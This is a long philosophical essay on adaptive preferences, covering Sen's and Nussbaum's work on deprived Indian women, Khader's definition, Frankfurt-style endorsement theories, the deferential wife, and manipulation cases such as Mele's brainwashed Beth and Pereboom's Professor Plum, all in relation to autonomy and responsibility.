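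The figures can't show what the widows thought or wanted. A widow may have felt unwell and kept quiet, or someone else in the household may have answered for her. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, note that relatives often speak for the sick in Indian health surveys. The pattern also has not lasted. In a 2004 national survey, Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, found that reported illness was 13 percent higher among older widows than among older widowers.

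Sen later made a similar argument about whole populations. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with very poor schools and clinics, has the lowest rate of reported illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. It is not plausible that Bihar is the healthiest of the three, and Sen suggests that educated people with access to doctors are better at recognizing their own illnesses.

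In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) found that the odds of reporting an illness were about one and a half times as high for Indians with no formal education as for the most educated. Srinivasan and colleagues found that poorer people also reported more illness in data from 2014. These results count against the idea that deprivation simply stops people from noticing that they are ill, but they don't show that poor people report all their illnesses. Someone who has four illnesses and mentions two still reports more than someone who has one and mentions it.

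A better test compares people's answers with medical examinations of the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, made this comparison for high blood pressure and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. This supports Sen's view that we shouldn't rely on self-reports alone. It is weaker evidence of adaptation, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people may fail to report it because they don't know they have it, not because they have resigned themselves to it. Researchers can get closer to adaptation with vignettes, in which everyone rates the health of the same imaginary patient. If widows call her healthy and widowers don't, the two groups are using different standards, but this doesn't show that the widows want good health less.

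### Capabilities and Nussbaum's list

In his capability approach, Sen proposes that we judge how people are doing by their functionings and capabilities rather than their satisfaction. Functionings are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. Her capability is the set of functionings she could achieve. A woman who fasts and a woman who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Sen thinks a society has to decide through public discussion which capabilities matter most, and he has declined to fix a list.

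That modesty makes adaptation a problem again, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. People raised to expect little may leave important capabilities off the list they draw up, or may have a capability and not use it because they think it isn't meant for people like them. Tania Burchardt found signs of the second problem in a study that followed people born in Britain in 1970. Many of them were able to stay in full-time education at sixteen, but whether they chose to depended heavily on how deprived their earlier lives had been. An observer who looks only at capabilities would see a free choice. David Clark reviewed the evidence from poorer countries and thought it gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was often hard to interpret.

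Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's surroundings. She thinks every government should guarantee its citizens at least a threshold level of each capability but leave them free not to use it, so a woman may fast or stay in an unhappy marriage as long as she could do otherwise.

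Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), builds much of her argument on the lives of two women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she didn't think she had rights that her husband was violating. Eventually she left. Her brothers lent her money for a sewing machine, and a women's organization later gave her a loan that freed her from depending on them. She went on to help other battered women take their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest, because she took it for granted that things would stay as they were.

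It isn't obvious that either woman's preferences had adapted. Vasanti presumably always ranked a marriage without beatings above one with them, and Jayamma would hardly have turned down equal pay. Each may have been making the best of the options she had, as the philosopher Harriet Baber argues of such cases. Nussbaum seems aware of the difficulty, since she wonders in passing whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse. The two cases are a problem for economists who treat a person's choices as revealing her preferences, and for governments that wait for complaints before acting. They are less of a problem for a welfarist who asks what Jayamma would choose if the kiln offered her equal pay.

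Nussbaum's position lies between two extremes. Subjective welfarism gives every existing preference equal weight in political decisions, so it provides no grounds for criticizing an unjust wage structure that the workers accept. What she calls platonism gives people's desires no role in justifying what is good for them, so it leaves out what Vasanti has learned from her own life. Nussbaum argues for her list independently of what people want, but she also expects informed people to want most of what is on it and treats their agreement as supporting evidence. People who have gained these capabilities rarely want to give them up, which helps her case. But Elster's industrial workers didn't want to go back either, and he did not think this alone showed that they were better off. Nussbaum needs the independent argument to explain why we should trust the later preference more than the earlier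 one.

### Deformed desires and informed-desire tests

Sen remarks that inequalities often survive because the people they deprive come to support them. Feminist philosophers developed a similar thought into an account of deformed desires, which oppression shapes and which help keep people oppressed. In *Femininity and Domination* (1990), Sandra Bartky discussed women's desire to look the way fashion and cosmetics companies tell them they should. Fulfilling this desire brings real pleasure and some pride in the skill it takes. But the companies that sell the remedies also create the feeling of inadequacy, so each success commits a woman further to standards she can never quite meet. Bartky also described a feminist, whom she called P., who was ashamed of her masochistic fantasies because they conflicted with her principles. Bartky doubted that P. could will them away. P. has a good idea of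 where her desires came from and still has them, which is hard to reconcile with Colburn's claim that adaptation works only while it is hidden.

Ann Cudd showed that people's choices can sustain oppression even if their desires have not changed. Suppose a couple with equal talents and no prejudices must decide which of them will stay at home with their baby. Since women earn less, the family loses less money if the mother stays. Many couples reason this way, so employers come to expect mothers to leave. They then pay women less and promote them less often, which leaves the next couple with the same choice. The mother's decision is rational. Her desire becomes deformed only if she comes to want a subordinate role for its own sake and would turn down an equal partnership. Better wages for women would give a mother who stays home for financial reasons a reason to choose differently, but might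 make no difference to one who wants the subordinate role.

An account of deformed desires should consider both a desire's origin and its effect. A woman who would have loved raising children in any society may reinforce employers' expectations by staying at home, but it would be unfair to call her love of it deformed. And not every desire with a bad origin helps to oppress people. For example, Breakey's tennis player now simply enjoys playing, although her parents forced her into the game.

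Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that informed-desire tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, don't rule out deformed desires, though one might hope that better information would remove them. A woman who wants above all to serve her husband may know exactly how much she gives up and how other couples live, and still think that this is what a good wife owes. The desire might be too deeply ingrained for facts to change it. She may also not recognize that she matters as much as her husband, and the test doesn't supply that claim, because it is evaluative and the standard informed-desire theory gives her only non-evaluative facts.

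Superson therefore adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that a deformed desire is irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. This gives the right result for the devoted wife, but it changes the kind of test being used, because the information test was supposed to identify a person's good without assuming what is valuable. Superson has to assume that people have equal worth. Nussbaum thinks this is unavoidable, arguing that any purely procedural test we could accept would contain so many values that it would amount to an account of the good. A defender of informed desire could reply that equal worth is a much thinner assumption than a list of ten capabilities. That seems right, although a thin assumption also settles fewer cases. For example, a woman can believe firmly in her equal worth and still want to give up her career for her children.

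### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), makes the reference to a person's good explicit. On the definition that Robeyns quotes from her, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing.
3. We do not think she would have formed it in conditions that were.

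The first condition excludes the fox, who can flourish without grapes, and the music lover who turned to philosophy. Khader keeps the notion of basic flourishing vague and minimal, because people from different cultures agree more about what a minimally decent life requires than about what makes a life excellent. The second condition excludes a wealthy mountaineer who risks her life on winter climbs, because deprivation didn't produce her preference, though it may be bad for her. The third excludes a poor woman who keeps severe religious fasts that she would have taken up even if she had lived comfortably.

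The third condition is the hardest to apply, because we have to judge what someone would have wanted in a life she didn't have. It also makes the verdict depend partly on what "we" think. Khader sometimes says instead that we expect the person to change her preference if her circumstances improve. This version is easier to test, but it isn't equivalent. Someone who has eaten last for forty years may keep doing so when there is plenty of food, even though she would never have started if there had always been plenty.

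The definition does not mention autonomy, and Khader thinks adding it would be a mistake. Suppose a woman regularly gives her sons the best food and goes hungry. She may have thought about it carefully and endorse it as part of being a good mother. If autonomy requires only reflection and endorsement, she is autonomous, while many comfortable people who have never examined their preferences are not. She may also accept less in only one part of her life, going hungry without complaint but fighting hard to keep her daughter in school. And going along with an unfair arrangement can be a shrewd way to secure other things she needs, such as her in-laws' protection. Natalie Stoljar, by contrast, argues that acting on false and oppressive norms can itself undermine a person's autonomy. Khader's position has a practical advantage, because an aid worker can recognize that a woman is malnourished without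 first deciding whether she is autonomous.

The aid worker can still misread what she sees, and Khader describes three common mistakes. She may treat an outside constraint as a fact about someone's psychology. This could easily happen with Jayamma, who had no way to make the kiln pay her more. She may think a woman doesn't value her health when the woman is trading some of it for her children's security. Or she may fail to recognize a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class. Khader therefore wants outsiders to deliberate with the people concerned, first about how the suspect preference affects people's basic flourishing and then, if it proves harmful, about how to change it.

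### A program in Andhra Pradesh

Near Mahabubnagar, in the dry interior of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising program arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker, washed more often and kept flies off their food.

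If we judged the program by the women's satisfaction, it might count as a failure until the water arrived, because it gave them desires that nobody had yet fulfilled. Sen would look at how well nourished the women were and how often they fell ill, and would find them badly off both before and after the program. He would see their new discontent as progress, because he thinks people often begin to question an inequality only once it has become a political issue. But his approach leaves the choice of priorities to public discussion, and if the village had held that discussion before the program, the women might not have mentioned water.

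Bodily health is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, so in her view the government owes the village clean water whether or not anyone there has asked for it. Each woman can then decide whether to use it. Nussbaum adds that the women were pleased with the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

Khader would first ask whether the women had an adaptive preference at all. They had never known anything else, and someone who doesn't know that her water is making her ill hasn't ranked dirty water above clean. She may need only information and a well. But if some women kept eating last after they had learned how it harmed them and there was enough food for everyone, their preference would meet Khader's first two conditions. It would also meet the third if they seemed unlikely to have formed the habit in better circumstances. An aid worker should then ask them why they do it. They might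 say that a wife who eats with the men risks a beating, and in that case lessons in nutrition would do little to help.

All three would supply the water, but they might disagree if money were short. Suppose the women, now fully informed, would rather have a bus to the nearest town, where they could earn wages, than a well. Nussbaum has reason to insist on the well if their health is below the threshold. Khader has reason to ask whether they have made a sensible trade-off that an outsider has missed, since with wages they might buy better food and depend less on their husbands. Her approach seems better suited here because the women know things about their households that no list contains. But deliberating with an outsider who controls the budget has risks too, because people who have learned to want what they can get may also learn to say what the outsider hopes to hear. When Nussbaum asked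 the women what had changed most in their lives, they answered at once, almost in chorus, that they were cleaner now. They may well have meant it, but they may also have been trying to please a visitor.

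## Endorsement by one's own higher-order desires and values

Khader's example of a woman who goes hungry so that her sons can eat is hard partly because the woman may approve of this on reflection. Many philosophers think this kind of approval makes a desire a person's own. They use a procedural criterion, which means they judge a preference by how a person formed, holds or reflects on it, not by what it is for. Most start from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*.

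### Three addicts

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. Second-order desires are desires about first-order ones, and Elster's character planners act on them. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them better, but who doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. If he also wanted it to move him, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

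Frankfurt compares three people with the same addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his condition. He wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that the craving moved him against his will. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would do what he could to revive his craving if it faded. The unreflective addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel just as torn as the unwilling one, but he has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thinks that all small children and nonhuman animals are wantons, and that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person.

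These cases suggest a simple test: a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. By this test, the craving is the willing addict's own but not the unwilling addict's, although it may feel the same to both and have the same chemical cause. The wanton has no preference about which desire moves him, so he has nothing for the craving to agree or conflict with.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) applies the idea to a person's reasons. He imagines a father who loves his son and suddenly has a desire to kill him. Frankfurt thinks this desire gives the father no reason to kill his son, because the father repudiates it. Some philosophers would say instead that he has a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh. On Frankfurt's view, a desire has authority over a person's choices only if she accepts it. A desire theorist could adopt a similar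 rule for well-being and deny that the unwilling addict benefits from getting his drug.

The willing addict matters most for adaptive preferences, because he is content with something he can't avoid. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, points out that Frankfurt's 1971 paper contains two ideas of freedom, only one of which the willing addict meets. His will isn't free, because it would have been the same whatever he wanted it to be, but he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has the will he wants. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt later dropped the first idea and kept the second. The willing addict would fail Elster's test, because he isn't free to abstain. He passes Frankfurt's, as would a fox who is glad to have lost his taste for grapes.

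### What gives the higher desire its authority

The unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving is itself only a desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why it should be any more his own than the craving is. The objection runs as follows:

1. Having a desire doesn't make it one's own, since the unwilling addict has his craving.
2. Frankfurt holds that a person makes a desire her own by endorsing it with a higher-order desire.
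3. This works only if the higher-order desire is her own.
4. But that is a desire too, so she must endorse it with a still higher one, and so on without end.
5. If she stops at some level, she needs a reason for stopping there, and the fact that one desire is about another isn't such a reason.

Watson adds that a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having several that conflict and not caring which of them wins.

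Frankfurt foresaw the regress and replied in 1971 that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher levels remains. Watson called this arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any further. Frankfurt later conceded, as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". In 1987 he tried to clarify it by comparing the person with someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but she can sensibly stop once she has no doubt left and believes that any further accurate check would give the same answer. This is a fair reply to the fifth step, since she has a reason to stop. But a sum has a right answer, which careful checking tends to reach, while Frankfurt denies that there is any independent fact about what we should care about. A person's confidence that she would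 approve of her desire again may therefore show only that she would reflect in the same way again.

By 1992 Frankfurt had stopped relying on decisions, partly because people can make decisions that they don't identify with. He now required the person to be satisfied with her higher-order desire, in the sense of having no interest in changing it. This satisfaction is the absence of any pull toward change rather than a further desire, so it needs no endorsement of its own. Rostbøll objects that a person who simply has no interest in changing closely resembles a wanton. Frankfurt had already answered that her lack of interest must come from understanding and evaluating her own state. Rostbøll doubts that she can evaluate it without taking a stance toward it, and if she does take a stance, the regress starts again. Frankfurt has a reply, because a woman who has considered changing and found no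 wish to is different from one who has never considered it. But whether her satisfaction counts as endorsement then depends on how well she considered changing.

He also requires very little for acceptance. In his later lectures, people make their desires their own by consenting to them, whether gladly or "in weary resignation". It doesn't matter how they came to have the desires, or even, he accepts, whether someone implanted the whole hierarchy. This is alarming as a test for adaptive preferences, because weary resignation is just what troubled Sen about the hopelessly deprived. It may still be a sensible account of living at peace with one's own temperament.

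### Values, reflection and policies

Watson's own solution is to distinguish valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. She acts freely when these values determine what she does. No regress begins, because she isn't ranking her desires. People mostly ask which action is most worth doing, and if they want a certain desire to move them, it is because they have already judged the action worthwhile.

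Watson also saw that not every unwelcome desire is an appetite. Someone whose upbringing taught him that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it when he sees no reason to stay married. Watson thinks this aversion is no more the man's own than a craving would be. That makes his account more useful than Frankfurt's for desires that people absorb from their society, at least when those people no longer agree with the desires. But the account has trouble with people who knowingly and happily do what they think is second best. Watson admitted in 1987 that someone may wholly embrace an action because it is fun or thrilling, without judging it the best thing to do.

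Gerald Dworkin was more concerned with how people come to endorse their desires. In the 1970s he held that a person is autonomous if she identifies with her desires and has procedural independence, meaning that manipulation, deception and the like haven't distorted her reflection. He used Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, to show that restraining someone can respect his autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he dropped the requirement that she identify with her desires. He now defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Under this definition, an unwilling addict can't become autonomous merely by giving up his objections. Dworkin wasn't much worried by the regress, since he thought people don't in fact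 keep reflecting through level after level. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) places him among those who answer the regress by appealing to a procedure, whereas Frankfurt and Michael Bratman appeal to the structure of a person's attitudes.

Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy made only of desires can't explain why one level has a special claim to be what the person really wants, but he thinks policies can. A self-governing policy is a general intention about how much weight to give something in deliberation, such as a policy of never treating one's desire for revenge as a reason. Intentions connect a person's present with her future, because in forming one she refers to herself as the one who will later carry it out. Bratman follows the tradition of John Locke, in which such psychological connections make someone the same person over time. Since policies help make her one continuing person,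 they have a better claim than a passing desire to settle what she really wants. They also cover choices that judgments of value leave open. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, can settle on a policy without believing that either choice is better.

The review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises two doubts. An angry man usually thinks "he deserves to suffer", not "I desire revenge", so it isn't clear how a policy about his desire would stop him from reasoning this way. And a mother may have a policy of favoring her own child while believing that the welfare of two other children matters more. Bratman wants to call her policy rational but hasn't explained why it doesn't conflict with her beliefs. Using his account to judge adaptive preferences raises a further difficulty, because someone can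 organize thirty years of her life around a policy of putting herself last, and the longer she has kept it, the stronger the case for calling it hers.

### When the lower desire is the truer one

Frankfurt and Watson both assume that when a person's reflective view conflicts with an urge, the reflective view is the one that is hers. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman challenged this in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986). She considered a woman who has learned to believe that her place is in the home and who accepts this when she thinks about it. Yet she is frustrated there, and keeps wanting something else. Friedman's argument is roughly this:

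1. A person's highest principles can come from her upbringing just as much as her lower desires can.
2. Her frustration may show that she cares about something her principles leave out.
3. So when the two conflict, it may be the principle, and not the desire, that is foreign to her.

In Watson's example, a man shrinks from divorce because of an inherited aversion that conflicts with the principle he thinks is right. If he had instead inherited the conviction that divorce is wicked, and kept longing to leave, Watson would have to side with the conviction. Whittingham's *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy* extends this objection to theories that single out privileged aspects of the self and put them in control.

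A defender of the hierarchy can reply that some urges should be overruled. Nobody thinks the father's impulse to kill his son might be his truest desire. Friedman can agree, because she doesn't give the lower desires priority either. She asks for integration in both directions, so that a person revises her principles in light of what she feels as well as the other way round. Frankfurt's better reply is that the frustrated housewife isn't wholehearted. While she is restless, she fails his later test, so he needn't say that her principle is more her own than her longing. But she could come to pass it if her longing faded because she had no prospect of another life, and then the process Elster warned about would have made her wholehearted.

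### A contented, deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and willingly moves to a new city for his career, thinking her own friendships unimportant by comparison. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She isn't frightened or unhappy. She agrees that women are as capable as men, but she believes a wife's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud to do it. Suppose she has also reflected on all this and has no wish to be different.

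The deferential wife wants to be moved by her desire to serve her husband, and she is satisfied with wanting this, so she passes both versions of Frankfurt's test. She passes Watson's because serving him is part of her idea of a good life. She also meets Bratman's condition, since a stable policy guides her deliberations. Dworkin asks only whether she can reflect critically and whether anyone has interfered with her reflection, and a conventional upbringing may not count as interference. Even Friedman's account gives little reason to question her preference, because she has no buried frustration.

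Some philosophers consider this result a strength of the procedural approach. A nun who has vowed obedience and a career soldier pass the test for the same reasons. Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person might choose to be a follower. If we said the wife failed the test because of what she wants, we would need a list of acceptable ways to live, and officials could use that list to dismiss women whose choices they disliked. Passing the test also does not imply that her life is going well, since Sen's underfed wife might pass too.

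Critics reply that her approval adds very little to her desire. The same people probably taught her, at the same time, to enjoy pleasing her husband and to believe that a wife should. If a teacher gives a pupil a wrong answer and a faulty method of checking it, the pupil will find the answer right however often he checks. This seems to me the more serious consideration about whether her preference is independent of her training, though it doesn't follow that anyone may overrule her.

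One response is to require better reflection. Richard Double, whom Rostbøll follows, complained that Frankfurt's test can show only that people feel free, since a grossly irrational person can be as decisive as anyone. (Taylor's *Identification and Quasi-Desires* similarly argues that Frankfurt's later account fails because it relies on a person's attitudes toward her own desires.) Double proposed five conditions: self-knowledge, reasonability, intelligence, efficacy and unity. Rostbøll uses them to examine the willing addict, who may believe that he takes drugs simply because he wants to, when he has adapted his second-order volition to a craving he can't resist. Rostbøll thinks unity, the condition that a single agent meets the other four, adds nothing to Frankfurt's account.

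The other four give us something to ask the wife:

- **Self-knowledge.** Does she know why she defers? She might say that she does it out of conviction when she mostly wants to avoid quarrels.
- **Reasonability.** Is she willing to examine her idea of a wife's role without relying on her inclination to serve?
- **Intelligence.** Can she use what she knows about other marriages, and notice if her beliefs conflict? She may hope, for example, that her daughter will never live like this.
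- **Efficacy.** If she concluded that she should defer less, could she bring herself to do it?

Endorsement that survives these questions deserves more weight than unreflective contentment. Some deferential wives would change their minds, and some who didn't would at least have shown that they weren't deceiving themselves. But the conditions are demanding, and many people with ordinary preferences would not meet them.

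Reasonability is the hardest condition to meet in full. Rostbøll says that the addict must evaluate his addiction independently of his inclination to take drugs. He can perhaps do this because he also cares about his health and his family. The wife may have no comparable values from which to evaluate her deference. Watson observed that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep. Frankfurt likewise thinks that someone who suspended all her convictions to be neutral couldn't begin to ask what to care about. So the wife can question her deference only if she holds some other value that conflicts with it, such as fairness or her hopes for her daughter.

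A deferential wife's values can't be disqualified merely because she got them from her upbringing, since her feminist critic's values came from somewhere too. Her upbringing matters because it may leave her with no values that would give her grounds to object. If she was taught to value fairness in general, with no exception for marriage, reflection may eventually lead her to ask for a fairer marriage. If she was also taught that fairness between husband and wife means each keeping to a proper role, she would reflect just as carefully, find no conflict, and sincerely endorse her deference.

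## Manipulated agents and the history of a value

The deferential wife approves of her desire to serve, but the people who taught her the desire probably taught her the approval too. Philosophers who find this suspicious often turn to a historical criterion, which makes a preference's authority depend partly on how the person acquired it. They support it with thought experiments about brainwashing, many of them by Alfred Mele.

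In the best-known case, which Cyr retells in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has decided, after years of careful thought, that many things matter more to her than philosophy, and she believes long days at the office would ruin her life. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out why Ann works so hard, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth then stays late to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before.

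The argument from this case runs as follows:

1. After the brainwashing, Beth's values and her attitudes toward them match Ann's in every relevant respect.
2. Ann governs herself when she lives by these values, and Beth does not.
3. If autonomy depended only on a person's present state of mind, two people who matched in this way would be equally autonomous.
4. So autonomy depends on something besides a person's present state of mind.
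5. The only relevant difference between Ann and Beth is how they came by their values, so autonomy depends partly on that.

One could resist the first premise by looking for a hidden inner difference. David Shoemaker suggested that people under mind control cannot critically examine their implanted motives. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) answers that a brainwasher needn't damage Beth's ability to reflect. The brainwasher can make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them, which is also how most people treat their deepest values.

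Most of this literature is about whether Beth is morally responsible for what she does, and only some of it is about whether she is autonomous. She may be responsible without being autonomous. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, attribute to John Martin Fischer the view that when we hesitate to blame a manipulated person, we are noticing that she has lost her autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. An argument that Beth is responsible for her actions may therefore leave open how much authority her new preferences have.

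### Three historical conditions

**Mele.** In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele held that a person does not autonomously possess a value if she is compelled to have it, in a special sense that Weimer sets out. Four things together make a value compelled:

- She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles.
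- As a result she is practically unable to shed it. Nothing she can voluntarily do would put her in a position to give it up, and events are not going to do this for her.
- She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
- She has no other values, and never had any, that would support her identifying with this one. (Other unsheddable implants don't count.)

The third condition exempts a smoker who hires a hypnotist. The fourth exempts someone whose implanted value only reinforces what she already cared about, so Beth is an imperfect example, since she already liked philosophy. Mele's later case of Sally is a clearer example. She goes to bed as one of the gentlest people on Earth, and during the night psychologists replace her values with those of a man who enjoys killing.

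Mele's account gives an odd result for the fox. The unconscious drive Elster describes presumably bypasses the fox's capacities for control. But whether the fox can shed his distaste for grapes seems to depend on whether someone is going to bring him a ladder, so his present autonomy would depend on what other people will do.

Weimer objects that the account ignores what happens after a person acquires a value. In Mele's example, an addiction specialist named Alice deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for research. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving. Since she carefully decided to produce it, nothing bypassed her capacities and the craving isn't compelled. Yet she plainly no longer governs herself in this respect. Requiring that people always be able to shed their values would be too strict, however. Martin Luther is supposed to have declared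 that he could do no other, and we don't usually conclude that his convictions were not his own. Weimer instead proposes that a person must be able to recognize when new evidence calls for reviewing a value, to review it rationally, and to change it if she then judges that she should. Luther meets this condition if he would have listened to proof that someone had forged his favorite passages of the Bible.

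The philosopher John Christman made the person's own view of the process decisive. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he held that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Before the brainwashing, Beth would have resisted the dean's plan, so her new values are not autonomous on his account.

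The test is harder to apply when a process changes the person's opinion of the process. Beth might be grateful to the dean now. Christman later dropped the requirement about resistance and asked whether the person would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it in light of its actual history. Weimer doubts that this version works for Ann and Beth, because Beth will answer from a state of mind that the brainwashers produced. She may learn what was done to her, find it distasteful, and still go back to her manuscript. The two versions also give different results for Breakey's tennis player. As a child she would surely have resisted how her parents made her love the game, but as an adult she may know exactly what they did and still feel that the love is hers. The later version seems right about her, though the earlier one seems right about Beth.

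**Fischer and Ravizza.** For John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves three things:

1. She sees herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
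2. She sees herself as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment.
3. She bases both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

People normally acquire these beliefs as children, when others praise and scold them. Fischer and Ravizza can say that Beth took responsibility for her old way of deliberating but not for the one the brainwashers installed.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, doubts that the third condition is needed. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because his belief that he deserves it came from surgery. Fischer and Ravizza's condition also has a limitation for the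 study of preferences. It applies to whole ways of deliberating, so a person might meet it even if one of her values came from a trick.

### Frankfurt's reply and agents without a past

Frankfurt rejects the second premise. He wrote in 2002 that if a man acts on a desire he wholeheartedly supports, "it really does not matter how he got that way". His only other condition is that the man's attitudes fit together well enough to be unequivocally his. Beth would therefore be as responsible as Ann if her brainwashing was thorough enough to meet both conditions.

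Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends much the same conclusion without relying on Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. In the version he discusses, the brainwashers turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, her victim faces real ill will, because she knows the injury is unjustified and counts her own desire as reason enough to inflict it. Talbert thinks blame is a response to such ill will, which we can recognize without knowing whether she helped to make herself that way.

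This is persuasive about blame, but we can resent what Beth does and still think that somebody took away the life she had chosen. Suppose the dean confesses and a clinic offers to restore her old values, but she refuses because she has a book to finish. On Frankfurt's view, her refusal has full authority. On a historical criterion it doesn't, but it doesn't follow that the clinic may treat her by force, which would bypass her capacities a second time. It would be reasonable to honor her refusal and still count her new contentment as poor evidence that the dean benefited her.

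Those who think a value's history matters must also say whether a person needs a past at all to be responsible. Mele imagined Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them. If she acts in her first moment, she has no history as an agent, good or bad, yet it is hard to say what she lacks. Donald Davidson would answer that a creature with no causal history has no thoughts, so she couldn't act. Mele therefore adds a second case. Scientists grow a human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then load it with a copy of a real person's psychology. This creature lives for one minute and makes one moral decision. Mele takes no side on whether it is responsible.

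Mele concludes that it is safest to require only that a responsible agent not have a bad history. In his current formulation, a person is not responsible for an action if, for years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, he was responsible for having those values, and recent manipulation without his consent radically reversed them. The new values must also leave him unable to do otherwise, or able only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost. Sally meets these conditions. Athena doesn't, because nobody erased any values of hers. Beth may not either, since her old values hardly ruled out wanting to stay late one evening. Mele offers the conditions as sufficient for excusing someone, so he can still excuse Beth on other grounds. But they suggest that much of what troubles us in these stories is the destruction of a character the victim had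 built.

### From manipulation to ordinary causes

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation for a more radical purpose. His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill a woman named White:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning egoistic enough to ensure the decision.
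2. They program him at the start of his life to reason this way.
3. He grows up in an egoistic society that trains him to reason this way.
4. He reasons this way as a result of ordinary causes in a deterministic world, with no manipulators.

In every case Plum endorses his desire and can respond to reasons, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no two neighboring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined all four decisions.

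Mele's zygote argument takes only one step, from a designed agent to ordinary people. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and exact present state of her deterministic universe, so when she creates a zygote in a woman named Mary, she knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. If Ernie isn't responsible, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from people who grow from ordinary zygotes in that universe, they aren't responsible either. Mele's historical condition can't excuse Ernie while leaving everyone else responsible, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass or values to erase.

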